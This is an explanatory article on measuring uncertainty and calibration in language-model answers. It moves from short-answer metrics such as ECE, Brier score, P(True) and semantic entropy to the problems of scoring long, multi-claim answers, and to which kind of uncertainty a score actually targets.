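# Measuring uncertainty in long, open-ended answers from language models

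## What calibration studies of short answers measured

A large language model is a program that writes text in reply to a request. Some of that text is false, and the false sentences usually read as smoothly as the true ones. Uncertainty quantification means scoring how unreliable a model's output may be, so that a reader or another program can decide what to trust and what to check.

A short answer, such as "Canberra" for the capital of Australia, is either right or wrong, so one score can express how likely it is to be right. A long answer runs to several sentences or more and makes many separate statements, some of which may be right and others wrong. The question is often open-ended too, so many different answers would satisfy it and there is no single reference answer to mark against. Researchers developed the basic measuring tools on short answers and turned to long ones only later.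 As recently as 2026, *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (Müller, Popovič and colleagues) introduced its benchmark as the first large-scale one for calibration on long scientific answers that require reasoning.

### How a model produces an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the text so far, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating this until it picks a token that marks the end.

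Greedy decoding picks the most probable next token each time. Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, so the same question can get different answers on different runs. A setting called temperature adjusts those probabilities. Near 0, sampling almost always picks the most probable token. At 1, it uses the model's own probabilities, and higher values make the probabilities more even.

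Multiplying the token probabilities gives the probability of a whole answer. If a model asked for the capital of India gives "New" a probability of 0.6 and then gives "Delhi" 0.95, "New Delhi" gets 0.57. This is the probability of one wording, not the probability that the answer is correct. The model also assigns probability to "Delhi" and "It's New Delhi", so it could name the right city every time and still give each wording a low probability. *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2022) likewise distinguishes uncertainty over tokens from uncertainty over the claim that the tokens express. Much of the work on short answers consists of ways around this problem.

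### Confidence, calibration and three scores

Confidence is an estimate, between 0 and 1, of the probability that an answer is correct. It is well calibrated when it matches how often answers are correct, so about 80% of the answers given a confidence of 0.8 should be correct. Checking this requires many answers. One wrong answer with a confidence of 0.8 is not by itself evidence of bad calibration, since a well-calibrated model would get about one in five such answers wrong.

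Expected calibration error, or ECE, summarises a whole set of answers. Sort the answers into bins by confidence. In each bin, take the gap between the average confidence and the share of correct answers, ignoring the sign. Then average the gaps, with each bin weighted by its size:

ECE = sum over bins of (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

Suppose a model answers ten questions. Five answers have a confidence of 0.9, and four of those are correct. The other five have a confidence of 0.6, and two are correct. Accuracy is 0.8 in the 0.9 bin, a gap of 0.1, and 0.4 in the 0.6 bin, a gap of 0.2. Each bin holds half the answers, so the ECE is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.15, compared with 0 for perfect calibration.

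The Brier score is calculated without bins. It is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. An answer with a confidence of 0.9 has a squared difference of 0.01 if it is correct and 0.81 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better, and giving every answer a confidence of 0.5 results in a score of 0.25.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well confidence ranks correct answers above incorrect ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting half. Perfect separation gives 1 and chance gives 0.5. AUROC does not measure calibration, and halving every confidence would leave it unchanged.

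ECE has the opposite blind spot. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, point out that a constant confidence equal to the overall accuracy yields an ECE of zero. In the example above the model got six of ten right, so it could attach 0.6 to everything:

| Confidence on the same ten answers | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
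|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 on five, 0.6 on five | 0.15 | 0.225 | 0.71 |
| 0.6 on all ten | 0 | 0.24 | 0.5 |

A constant confidence equal to the model's average accuracy has a perfect ECE, but it doesn't help anyone decide which answers to check. An ECE reported without an AUROC or a Brier score therefore deserves some suspicion.

### Choosing among candidate answers

The simplest way to avoid the wording problem is to fix the possible answers in advance. *How Can We Know When Language Models Know* (Jiang, Araki and colleagues, 2020) did this for three models, T5, BART and GPT-2. Most of the experiments used a T5 with 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and UnifiedQA, a version of T5 trained further on question answering.

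Their multiple-choice data covered school science (ARC, OpenbookQA, QASC), common sense (CommonsenseQA, Winogrande, PIQA, SIQA) and reading comprehension (RACE, MCTest), plus a harder mixed test they called MT-test. For each question, they computed the probability of each option as a continuation of the text, then divided it by the sum of the probabilities for all the options. This gave each option a confidence relative to the others.

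They also used extractive datasets such as SQuAD and NewsQA, where the answer is a span of words from a given passage. A passage contains too many spans to treat each one as a candidate, so they took the ten most probable first tokens that occur in the passage, scored the possible continuations of each up to a length limit, and kept the five highest-scoring spans as candidates.

The abstract's answer to whether the models were calibrated is "a relatively emphatic no". On the multiple-choice sets reserved for evaluation, plain T5 had an accuracy of 31.3% and an ECE of 0.231. UnifiedQA did much better, with an accuracy of 76.9% and an ECE of 0.095, but on MT-test its accuracy fell to 43.7% and its ECE rose to 0.222. Most confidences were close to 0 or 1. For example, given the stem "Oxygen and sugar are the products of", the model assigned a confidence of 1.00 to respiration and 0.00 to photosynthesis,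 the correct answer.

Several repairs helped:

- Further training that pushes the correct candidate above the wrong ones by a margin cut UnifiedQA's ECE from 0.095 to 0.057 on the multiple-choice sets.
- Temperature scaling, which divides the log-probabilities of the candidates by one constant fitted on other data, then cut the ECE on MT-test from 0.144 to 0.075. It leaves the order of the candidates alone, so accuracy did not move.
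- Paraphrasing attacked the wording problem directly. The authors translated each candidate into German and back to get variants, and added up their probabilities. In one case the correct answer "devoted" had a probability of 0.04, while "dedicated" had 0.94.
- Adding the opening sentences of a relevant Wikipedia article to the question also lowered the error a little.

Adding the last three methods to the margin training brought the multiple-choice ECE down to 0.044 but lowered accuracy by about two points. On the extractive sets, even the best method reduced the ECE only from 0.114 to 0.103. Jiang and colleagues suspected the candidate lists, which a search procedure had assembled without human curation. The approach may therefore not carry over to free text, where there is no candidate list.

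Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) got a better result with a different format in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. The group, at the AI company Anthropic, tested its own models with 800 million, 3 billion, 12 billion and 52 billion parameters. The prompt showed the question with lettered options, and the group measured the probability the model assigned to each letter. Because a single token represents each option, the option's probability is not split among paraphrases.

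In this format, the larger models were well calibrated on the multiple-choice tasks of BIG Bench (a large collection of varied tests), on MMLU (an exam-style benchmark), and even on TruthfulQA, whose questions are designed to elicit common misconceptions. Calibration improved with model size and when the prompt included a few solved examples. Comparing these results with the earlier ones requires care, because Jiang and colleagues computed ECE over all candidates with bins of equal width, while Kadavath and colleagues used only the top choice and bins with equal numbers of predictions.

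The good calibration was also fragile. Replacing the last option with "none of the above" lowered both accuracy and calibration, and even the 52-billion-parameter model chose that option too rarely. Comparing concrete options is apparently easier than judging each on its own. Calibration also got worse when the model had to write out the text of the option instead of its letter, although the questions and options were the same.

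### Judging an answer the model has written

Most requests come without options. For these, Kadavath and colleagues tried two other measures, P(True) and P(IK).

To compute P(True), the model first samples an answer at temperature 1. A new prompt then repeats the question, shows the proposed answer and asks whether it is (A) true or (B) false. P(True) is the probability the model gives to "(A)". The wording of the answer no longer matters much, because this is the probability of a verdict on the answer. P(True) was tested on trivia (TriviaQA), passages with a missing last word (Lambada), arithmetic, school mathematics problems (GSM8k) and Python programming tasks (HumanEval).

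Without solved examples in the prompt, P(True) separated right from wrong answers but was poorly calibrated, with typical values near 0.5. With twenty examples, calibration became reasonable, and answers with P(True) above 0.5 were correct far more often than answers in general. Results on the short-answer tasks improved further when the model saw five of its own samples before judging one of them. Samples from smaller models were easier for models of every size to classify, which suggests that a model's own mistakes are among the hardest for it to catch.

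P(IK), where IK stands for "I know", is the probability that the model will answer a given question correctly, estimated before it produces any answer. To teach the model to estimate it, the authors sampled 30 answers to each TriviaQA question and counted the correct ones. They fine-tuned the model, with an extra output attached, to predict that success rate from the question alone. The table gives results for the 52-billion-parameter model, first when trained on trivia only and then when trained on every task except GSM8k.

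| Test set | AUROC, trained on trivia | AUROC, trained on four tasks | Brier score, trained on trivia | Brier score, trained on four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.864 | 0.873 | 0.151 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 | 0.194 | 0.042 |
| Lambada | 0.606 | 0.853 | 0.431 | 0.108 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 | 0.164 | 0.109 |
| GSM8k | 0.624 | 0.752 | 0.200 | 0.121 |

The arithmetic row shows why the metrics should be read together. A predictor trained only on trivia ranked arithmetic questions very well (0.928), but its probabilities were inaccurate enough that its Brier score was not far below the 0.25 that a constant prediction of 0.5 would get. On Lambada, its Brier score was much worse than the constant's because it gave low scores to everything. The GSM8k Brier scores make the method look better than it is, as the authors note, because the model failed most of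 those problems, so low predictions nearly always scored well.

P(IK) responded to information in the prompt. It was 18% for a question about which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, and rose to 78% when the Wikipedia article on the Idaho hall preceded the question. It is less clear how much P(IK) reflects the particular model rather than the general difficulty of a question. In a comparison of two models with different training data, one model's average P(IK) was slightly higher on questions that only it answered correctly (0.463) than on questions that only the other did (0.408).

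### Single numbers and single verdicts

In this literature, "a single number" can mean a short answer, such as a number, a letter, or a phrase. It can also mean one confidence score that a study assigns to a whole answer of any length.

The arithmetic experiment by Lin and colleagues is single in both ways. They trained GPT-3, a 175-billion-parameter model, to write its confidence after its answer, so its reply to "What is 952 – 55?" is an integer followed by a confidence such as "61%". Confidence that a model states in its output, as a number or in words, is called verbalized confidence. They trained GPT-3 on about 10,000 addition and subtraction questions, using its accuracy on each type of question as the target confidence for questions of that type.

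"Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words" also tested the model on types of question it had not been trained on. On questions with several correct answers, such as naming a prime below some limit, the model's stated confidences had a Brier score of 0.220 (lower is better), against 0.374 for the probability of the answer's tokens. On multiplication and division, the stated confidences did worse, scoring 0.155 against 0.104, and giving every question the same fixed confidence scored 0.153. The model's calibration therefore carried over only partly to new types of question. The result was still notable in 2022 because the model was, to the authors' knowledge, the first to state calibrated confidence in its own answers in plain language.

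Kadavath and colleagues also tested what they called long-form answers. These included GSM8k solutions, which are worked arguments of several lines, and HumanEval answers, which are pieces of code. But each solution or program got only one P(True) and one verdict. For GSM8k, the verdict depended on the final number, so a solution with a faulty step still counted as correct if that number was right. For code, the verdict came from tests, and a function with one bad line failed as a whole.

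Judging a whole answer as either correct or incorrect is sensible for a program, which has to work, but it is a poor fit for a biography in which three of forty claims are false.

Even when the model gave a single verdict on each answer, longer outputs were harder to assess. Five comparison samples improved P(True) less on GSM8k and HumanEval than on short answers. The paper also tested entropy, a measure of how widely the sampled answers vary, since a model that knows the answer should keep giving it. On HumanEval, entropy became a weaker signal of error as models grew, because larger models solved harder problems in many different correct ways. Entropy is likely to have the same problem wherever many answers are acceptable.

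All of these authors saw more work to do. Jiang and colleagues left out free-form questions because they could not mark the answers reliably. A paraphrase of a correct answer is also correct, and they had no good way to detect paraphrases. Lin and colleagues listed long-form question answering among the formats for future work. Kadavath and colleagues wrote that they ultimately wanted models that express calibrated confidence while writing long responses in dialogue.

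### Short-answer calibration in 2025 and 2026

Language models are miscalibrated on short answers too. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested eleven models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. The models' stated confidence averaged 88%, but their accuracy was 79%. They were more overconfident on harder questions and underconfident on easy ones, a pattern familiar from psychology.

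Their cleanest evidence comes from a task where actuarial tables supply the true probabilities. The model guesses the age at which a person of a given sex and current age will die, and states how likely the guess is to be within a certain number of years. For a margin of one year, mean confidence was 34.2% and the true probability was 9.6%. For a margin of twenty years, mean confidence was 80.5% and the true probability was 92.0%. Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, were much better calibrated than chat models, with an average ECE of 0.037 compared with 0.150. The data company Scale (2025) similarly found much lower calibration errors for OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini than for their predecessors on Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test of academic knowledge.

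Part of the overconfidence comes from the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Kadavath and colleagues had already found that models tuned on human feedback were poorly calibrated, and that raising the temperature to 2.5 largely fixed this. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) used MMLU to compare six open-weight models before and after such tuning. The tuned models were more accurate, but in the usual chat format their ECE was on average 15.8 percentage points higher than that of the untuned versions. They also presented identical answers as either the model's own or the user's. Confidence was 16 to 27 points higher when the answer was presented as the model's own, depending on how the researchers asked for it.

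Rewarding calibration during training has limited benefits. Wang and colleagues examined three small reasoning models and found that fewer than 5% of stated confidences were below 0.5, and that wrong answers also received high values. Training one of the models, Qwen3-8B, with a penalty for miscalibration lowered its ECE but did not raise its AUROC. The trained model's accuracy dropped by 39.1% from an easier mathematics benchmark to a harder one, while its mean confidence dropped by only 9.7%.

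## Why one score does not describe a long answer

Suppose a model is asked for a biography of Marie Curie and writes about 200 tokens containing ten claims. A claim is a short, self-contained statement that a reader can check as true or false. Eight are right: Curie was born in Warsaw, was born in 1867, studied at the Sorbonne, married Pierre Curie in 1895, discovered polonium with him, discovered radium with him, shared the 1903 Nobel Prize in Physics and died in 1934. The other two, that she won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1912 and that she died in Paris, are wrong. She won the prize in 1911 and died in a sanatorium in the French Alps.

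Real answers tend to be longer than this. In *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2025) had two models write biographies of the same 50 people. GPT-4o-mini made about 26 claims per biography and Llama-3-8B about 35. The errors appear among true statements, in the same confident tone. Llama's biography of Andrew Shue correctly describes him as an actor and former professional footballer, but credits him with Emilio Estevez's role in *The Breakfast Club*.

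### Neither "correct" nor "incorrect" fits

Calculating calibration in the short-answer studies required marking each answer correct or incorrect. Marking the Curie biography incorrect treats it the same as one that a model invented entirely, while marking it correct hides its two errors. A cut-off, such as counting an answer as correct if at least 80% of its claims are right, would settle which mark to give, but one more wrong claim would then change the mark even though most of the text was just as good.

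Requiring every claim to be right is a stricter standard for longer answers. If each claim independently has a 95% chance of being right, an answer with ten claims has a 60% chance of being entirely right, and an answer with forty claims has a 13% chance. A perfectly calibrated confidence that the whole text is free of errors would therefore be low for most long answers, including very good ones.

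The share of correct claims, 0.8, is a more sensible number, but it doesn't show where the errors are. Attaching 0.8 to each of the ten claims repeats the constant-confidence trick and gives a perfect ECE and an AUROC of 0.5. A reader who wants to correct the biography still has to check all ten claims, and a biography with the wrong birthplace and the wrong husband would get the same 0.8. For this reason, Bakman and colleagues call a single score for a whole long response "both impractical and undesirable".

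The score of 0.8 is the best case, because calculating it requires knowing the true share. The scores researchers actually compute for whole answers have further problems.

### Sequence probability mostly measures length

Sequence probability, the product of the token probabilities, shrinks with every extra token. If each token has probability 0.9, the 200-token biography gets 0.9²⁰⁰, or about 7 in 10 billion. A 100-token biography with the same probability per token gets about 27 in a million, some 38,000 times as much, because it is shorter and not because of the facts in it.

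The usual remedy is length normalization, which divides the logarithm of the sequence probability by the number of tokens. Both biographies then get the same score, equivalent to a probability of 0.9 per token. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, point out that this amounts to assuming that expected uncertainty does not depend on length. That is sometimes roughly true, but it is doubtful for a trivia question whose reference answer is a word or two, where a model that rambles may well be less certain.

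Normalization also leaves the wording problem untouched. In a long answer, uncertainty about phrasing can easily outweigh uncertainty about facts, because most tokens carry no fact that anyone would check:

| Token probabilities in a 200-token biography | Average per token (geometric mean) |
|---|---|
| All tokens at 0.9 | 0.900 |
| The year of the chemistry prize at 0.3, the rest at 0.9 | 0.895 |
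| Ten harmless choices of words at 0.5, the rest at 0.9 | 0.874 |

The model was close to guessing the year, but that lowered the score only slightly. Ten places where it could equally well have written "studied" or "attended" lowered the score five times as much.

### Correcting for length

Dividing by length does not completely remove the length effect. Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025), in *UNCERTAINTY-LINE*, measured what remains. They had models with 8 or 9 billion parameters produce outputs for 2,000 items from each of several datasets, then fitted straight lines to each uncertainty score and to output quality as functions of output length. The table shows the slopes for Llama 3.1 8B on rescaled axes. A positive slope for an uncertainty score means that longer outputs look less certain.

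| Task | Uncertainty from sequence probability | Uncertainty averaged per token | Output quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| German–English translation (WMT14) | 0.445 | −0.076 | −0.027 |
| News summaries (XSum) | 0.142 | −0.261 | 0.062 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 0.418 | −0.109 | −0.277 |

Averaging per token reversed the bias, so longer outputs looked more certain. A plausible reason is that later tokens are easier to predict because they have more text before them. The mathematics row is worrying because longer solutions were wrong more often but had per-token scores that indicated greater reliability.

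The correction, also called UNCERTAINTY-LINE, estimates the length effect from data and subtracts it:

1. Collect a set of outputs and fit predicted uncertainty = α × length + β.
2. For a new output, subtract the predicted uncertainty from the measured one. The remainder shows how uncertain the output is compared with others of its length.
3. If quality itself depends on length, fit a second line, predicted quality = δ × length + γ, and subtract that too. This restores the part of the length effect that reflects real differences in quality.

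If the fitted line is 0.1 × length + 1, a 200-token answer has a predicted uncertainty of 21 and a 100-token answer has a predicted uncertainty of 11. If their measured uncertainties are 21 and 15, subtracting the predictions gives corrected scores of 0 and 4. The short answer therefore looks worse after correction, even though its raw score is lower. Steps 1 and 2 need no labels, but step 3 needs some outputs with known quality.

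Vashurin and colleagues judged the result by the prediction-rejection ratio, or PRR. They discarded outputs one at a time, most uncertain first, and tracked the average quality of the rest. The PRR is the gain over discarding at random, divided by the gain from discarding in the ideal order, so random scores have a PRR of 0 and perfect scores have a PRR of 1. On translation, with quality measured by COMET, the correction raised the PRR of sequence probability by 0.09 on average and that of the per-token average by 0.05. On GSM8K, it raised the PRR of the per-token average by 0.09 but did not change that of sequence probability. On summaries, the gains were between 0.01 and 0.03.

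These are useful gains for a method that needs so little computation. But for Llama on GSM8K, the best PRR of any score tested rose only from 0.36 to 0.40 with the correction, so length was only a small part of the problem. The paper acknowledges that a straight line may also fit badly where uncertainty rises and falls over a dialogue or a chain of reasoning. Its tests cover translations, one-sentence summaries and mathematics problems with one final answer, none of which has many claims to be judged separately. For the Curie biography, the correction would allow a fairer comparison with biographies of other lengths, but it would not reveal that the year and the place of death are wrong.

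### Grouping sampled answers by meaning

Kuhn and colleagues addressed the wording problem with semantic entropy. The method samples several answers to the same question and groups those that mean the same thing. It compares answers using an entailment model, which estimates whether one text implies, contradicts or is neutral towards another. Two answers share a group if each implies the other, given the question. The method then adds up the probabilities of the answers in each group. The score is the entropy over the groups, −Σ p ln p, where p is the probability of a group.

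In their example, a model asked for the capital of France gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5, "It's Paris" 0.4 and "London" 0.1. Treated as three different answers, these have an entropy of 0.94. Grouping the first two gives probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and an entropy of 0.33, which better reflects how sure the model is. If the answers had been Paris, Rome and London with the same probabilities, grouping would have left the entropy at 0.94.

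Semantic entropy works well on short answers. With ten samples per question from OPT, an open 30-billion-parameter model, it had an AUROC of 0.83 on TriviaQA and 0.77 on CoQA, a set of conversational questions about a given passage. On TriviaQA, the samples formed 1.89 groups on average when the model's answer was correct and 3.89 when it was wrong. Counting the groups alone gave an AUROC of 0.79.

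If we sample ten biographies of Curie, two of them belong in the same group only if each implies everything in the other, so one extra fact is enough to separate them. Suppose a model makes no mistakes, knows fifteen facts worth mentioning and picks ten at random each time. It has 3,003 possible selections, so ten samples will all be different more than 98% of the time. When they are, each biography forms its own group. If the probability of a group is its share of the samples, the entropy is then ln 10, or about 2.3, which is the highest possible value for ten samples and the same score that a model would get for inventing ten different biographies.

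Nguyen, Payani and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *Beyond Semantic Entropy*, found that longer answers tended to form more semantic groups, even at short lengths. For Llama-3.1-8B on SQuAD, the rank correlation between average answer length and number of groups was 0.83, although the model's answers averaged only about four words across the question-answering datasets they used. They note that once nearly every answer has its own group, semantic entropy weighted by sequence probabilities reduces to ordinary entropy over wordings, which it was meant to replace. Their alternative replaces the groups with graded similarity between samples. They tested it only on single-sentence outputs and left paragraphs to future work.

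Another limitation of semantic entropy is that it scores the question, so every answer sampled for that question gets the same value, as Bakman and colleagues observe. A Curie biography with two errors would get the same score as one with none. A later version of the method avoids both problems by using separate questions about each claim.

### Long texts on one topic look alike

Measuring how similar the samples are as whole texts, instead of using all-or-nothing grouping, tends to fail in the opposite direction, by making different answers look alike. A biography with 1911 in it and one with 1912 have the same subject, the same structure and almost all the same words. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Luq*, found that earlier methods gave unexpectedly high similarity across all pairs of responses when the texts were longer, so they scored sentence by sentence instead.

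Both faults appear even in short answers. Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, built sets of 1,000 answer pairs to test the tools that compare samples. In one set, each pair contained a correct answer and a copy with only the key fact changed. A general-purpose sentence encoder, which turns texts into vectors that software can compare, gave these contradictory pairs an average similarity of 0.91. Another set paired correct answers of very different lengths, like "It is Paris." and "The capital city of France is indeed Paris." Entailment models gave these pairs an average score of only 0.29.

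Hoche and colleagues then trained their own comparison model, which reads the question along with each answer. The best method using it had a mean AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.68 for the best existing method. The training assumes that all correct answers to a question mean the same thing. This is reasonable when the question asks for a capital city but false when it asks for a biography, because two entirely correct biographies of Curie can share almost no claims.

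High similarity can also be misleading when the comparison is accurate. In *IUQ*, Fan, Duan and Xu (2026) give the example of a model that gets a person's profession wrong and then makes up a whole career to match. Further samples look much the same, so the model appears confident. But when asked separately what the person did for a living, it gives inconsistent answers. Each token in a long answer depends on the text before it, so an early mistake can lead the rest of the answer to agree with it.

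### Nineteen methods on long answers

An alternative to these weak whole-answer scores is to split the text into claims and run a short-answer method on each. Bakman and colleagues tried this with 19 methods, including semantic entropy, P(True) and stated confidence. They used the 50 biographies and 50 answers to questions on broader topics from the LongFact-Objects dataset. GPT-4o-mini split the answers into claims, and an automated checker with access to Google Search labelled each claim as supported or unsupported.

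A short-answer method expects a question and an answer, and a claim from a biography comes without a question of its own. The authors compared three ways to supply one:

- Keep the original request and treat the claim as the answer to it. Here "Curie won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1912" becomes an answer to "Tell me a bio of Marie Curie".
- Have the model write a question that the claim would answer, such as "When did Curie win the Nobel Prize in Chemistry?", and pair it with the claim.
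- Write the question, then have the model answer it afresh. If the new answer agrees with the claim, the claim gets the uncertainty of the new answer. Otherwise its uncertainty is set to infinity.

Answering from scratch worked best overall. Keeping the original request worked worst, which makes sense because a single sentence about a prize is an improbable reply to a request for a life story, whether or not the sentence is true. Averaging over five questions per claim nearly always worked better than using one.

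PRR was still clearly lower than on short trivia questions. The topics and the way of judging correctness also differed, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of length, and a hundred questions is a small sample. Even so, it shows that good results on TriviaQA are weak evidence of performance on long answers. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) likewise describes short-answer methods as limited both in locating errors and in scoring long responses as a whole.

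### When one score is enough

None of this makes whole-answer scores worthless. Zhang and colleagues compared several of them with the share of supported facts in biographies. A useful uncertainty score should have a strongly negative correlation with that share. These are the Pearson correlations for three open models:

| Whole-answer score | Yi-34B-Chat | Tulu-2-70B | Vicuna-33B |
|---|---|---|---|
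| Sequence probability | −0.21 | −0.17 | −0.29 |
| Number of meaning groups | −0.26 | −0.21 | −0.20 |
| Semantic entropy | −0.56 | −0.51 | −0.59 |
| Word overlap between samples | −0.70 | −0.56 | −0.38 |

Sequence probability and the number of groups do badly, as expected from the arguments above. Semantic entropy does better than the ten-biographies example suggests, perhaps because this version also uses the samples' probabilities, which still vary when the groups do not. Plain word overlap does best on two of the models. Long texts on one topic may all look alike, but they look more alike for some topics than for others, which is enough for a ranking. The same paper's sentence-based score reached −0.72 to −0.78 when averaged over the whole answer.

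Much of this signal probably comes from differences between topics. Zhang and colleagues found that models were more accurate and less uncertain about people who appear more often in Wikipedia. A score can show that a model is more reliable on Marie Curie than on a minor politician without showing which of its claims about Curie are wrong.

One score is enough for some decisions. A program may have to choose between showing an answer and withholding it, or between two models' answers to the same question. Zhang and colleagues took the answer from whichever model had the lowest uncertainty, which improved factuality by up to 5%. PRR suits such uses because it measures how well a score ranks whole outputs. But a program that can only show or withhold the whole Curie biography must either lose its eight correct claims or pass on its two false ones.

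A keep-or-discard rule also needs a threshold, and a threshold set on one dataset tends to work less well on another. Bakman and colleagues set thresholds on one dataset to catch a chosen share of wrong answers, then measured the share they caught on another. For Llama-3-8B on TriviaQA, P(True) thresholds missed their targets by an average of 3.5 percentage points when set on other TriviaQA questions and 25.5 points when set on GSM8K. For semantic entropy, the average miss rose only from 3.5 to 7.3 points. Those tests used short answers and mathematics problems, so a threshold for biographies would need to be tested on biographies.

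## Choosing what the uncertainty is about

Suppose ten people ask a model for a biography of Marie Curie, and ten others ask it to suggest a name for a bakery. If the biographies give three different birth years, at least two of those years are wrong, so the date needs checking. Ten different bakery names don't indicate a mistake, but the bakery request would still get the highest possible semantic entropy score.

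Even among sampled biographies of the same person, only some differences are a warning sign, because correct biographies can include different facts. Wang and Holmes (2024) note in *On Subjective Uncertainty Quantification and Calibration in Natural Language Generation* that a model that is certain of its answer can still appear completely uncertain if it gives different supporting facts each time.

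Texts can differ for several reasons other than error. Baan, Daheim and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertainty in Natural Language Generation*, trace the variation in human writing to three steps. People may read a request differently ("I have a date" could refer to a fruit or an appointment), choose different things to say (as with bakery names), or put the same thing in different words ("Paris" and "It's Paris").

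### Five targets

"How uncertain is this answer?" can therefore be at least five questions:

| Target | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Factual correctness | Is the statement true? | A biography dates Curie's chemistry prize to 1912 |
| Support by a source | Does the supplied text back the statement? | A summary adds a true fact that the article lacks |
| Ambiguity in the request | Is it clear what the user wants? | "Write a biography of John Smith" |
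| Variety among good answers | How widely do acceptable answers range? | Names for a bakery |
| Agreement with the model's internal state | Does the stated confidence match the model's other signals? | A model writes "certainly 1911", but its samples split between 1911 and 1912 |

An uncertainty score that works for one target can fail for another. If an article gives the wrong year and a summary repeats it, the summary matches its source but is factually wrong. Ten biographies of John Smith can disagree without containing any errors if each describes a different person, and the useful response is to ask which one the user means. A model's stated confidence can also match its internal confidence when the answer is wrong, because the internal confidence was misplaced.

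*Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) surveys 159 papers and sorts them by what the uncertainty is about. It counts 146 that test correctness, 11 that test support by a source ("grounding"), 3 that test problems with the request ("underspecification") and 6 that test agreement between a model's own signals ("faithfulness"). Some papers fall into more than one category. The survey has no category for variety among good answers. So when a paper reports that an uncertainty method works, this nearly always means that the method detects wrong answers, which is weak evidence that it would detect an ambiguous request.

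The survey also separates three choices that papers tend to run together:

- The target is the property that the score should predict, such as correctness.
- The criterion is the rule that decides whether a particular answer has the property.
- The metric measures how well the scores track those verdicts, as AUROC and ECE do.

If the reference answer is "Warsaw" and the model writes "She was born in Warsaw," an exact-match criterion marks the answer wrong, while a criterion based on meaning marks it right. The same uncertainty scores can therefore produce a different AUROC under each criterion, even with the same target and metric. Liang and colleagues complain that papers often compare results without stating the criterion they used.

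The criterion can also leave out part of the target. Grounding covers both whether a passage supports a statement and whether the model used the passage. These can differ, because a model could write a supported sentence from memory. The survey found that researchers test most grounding methods only on support, even though many of the methods are designed to detect use.

### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

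An older approach divides uncertainty by its source. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness that more knowledge would not remove, while epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, so more data could reduce it. *Statistical Methods in Generative AI* (2025) gives the request "Choose between A and B uniformly at random" as an example of purely aleatoric uncertainty. The request is clear, but the outcome is random. A model that is unsure where Curie was born has epistemic uncertainty.

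The usual way to separate them treats the model's parameters, θ, as uncertain too. For a request x and an output y,

H[y | x] = average over θ of H[y | x, θ] + I[y; θ | x]

The left side is the total entropy. The first term on the right is the entropy that remains once the parameters are fixed, which counts as aleatoric uncertainty. The second is the mutual information between the output and the parameters, which counts as epistemic uncertainty. It measures how much we would learn about the output from knowing the right parameters.

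Total entropy can be the same whether the uncertainty is aleatoric or epistemic. Suppose two versions of a model are equally plausible. When asked to choose between A and B at random, each version gives both options a probability of 0.5. The total entropy is ln 2, or about 0.69, and all of it is aleatoric. When asked for Curie's birthplace, one version always answers Warsaw and the other always answers Kraków. The total entropy is again 0.69, but all of it is epistemic, because the versions disagree and neither varies its own answer. *What "Form" of Uncertainty Does Conformal Prediction Quantify?* (2026) reports the same result in a classification test, where entropy was at its maximum both where the uncertainty was almost all aleatoric and where it was all epistemic.

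The formula is hard to apply to a language model because it needs a distribution over billions of parameters, and users normally get one fixed set, if they can see the parameters at all. Sampling ten answers from that set varies the tokens but not the parameters θ, so it cannot separate the two terms. Researchers can approximate the distribution, for example by training several variants of part of a model.

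Baan and colleagues raise a deeper objection to the division itself, arguing that it confuses the source of the uncertainty with whether anyone can reduce it. Variation in human-written data usually counts as irreducible, though clearer instructions to the writers would reduce it. Nobody can reduce uncertainty about parameters in a system that does not represent it, yet this uncertainty usually counts as reducible.

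Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that published definitions conflict so much that some schools see maximum epistemic uncertainty where others see nearly the minimum. They propose that work on interactive models should focus on missing information in the request, follow-up questions that could supply it, and richer ways to express the uncertainty that remains. For example, the variety in answers to the bakery request looks irreducible until the model asks what the bakery sells.

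*Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation* (2026) splits entropy by clarifying the question instead of varying the parameters. It collects several answers to each clarified version, calls the average entropy within a version epistemic, and calls the rest aleatoric. This reverses the labels in the Bayesian formula, where the average entropy after conditioning is the aleatoric part. If a request for bakery names is clarified to "a French bakery in a small town", many good names are still possible, and their variety would, oddly, count as missing knowledge.

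I would not conclude from this that reducibility is useless, and neither would Wang and Holmes, who tie it to a particular action.

Researchers estimated how much a model's expected loss would fall if it had more examples to learn from. In a test translating English into Kurdish and Tamil, models given four example translations could pass difficult sentences to a version given 128. For both GPT models, using this estimate to choose which sentences to pass on worked better than choosing at random. Using total uncertainty did not always work better than chance, because it can be high when two wordings are equally good, and extra examples don't help in that case.

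### Deciding which differences count

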